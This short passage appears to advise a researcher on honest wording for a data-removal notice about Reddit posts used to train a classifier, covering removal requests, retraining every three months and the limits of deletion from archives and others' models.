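- "You can also ask us to remove a post that is still on Reddit. We will answer within a month."
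- "We retrain our own classifier every three months without the posts that people have deleted."
- "We can't remove your post from archives, from copies held by people we don't know, or from models that others have already trained."

She should avoid telling people that deleting a post removes it from AI, or that their posts are anonymous. She also shouldn't promise to check forever unless somebody has agreed to pay for it. If the grant ends in 2029, she can promise weekly checks until then and say that she will take the list offline if nobody takes over.
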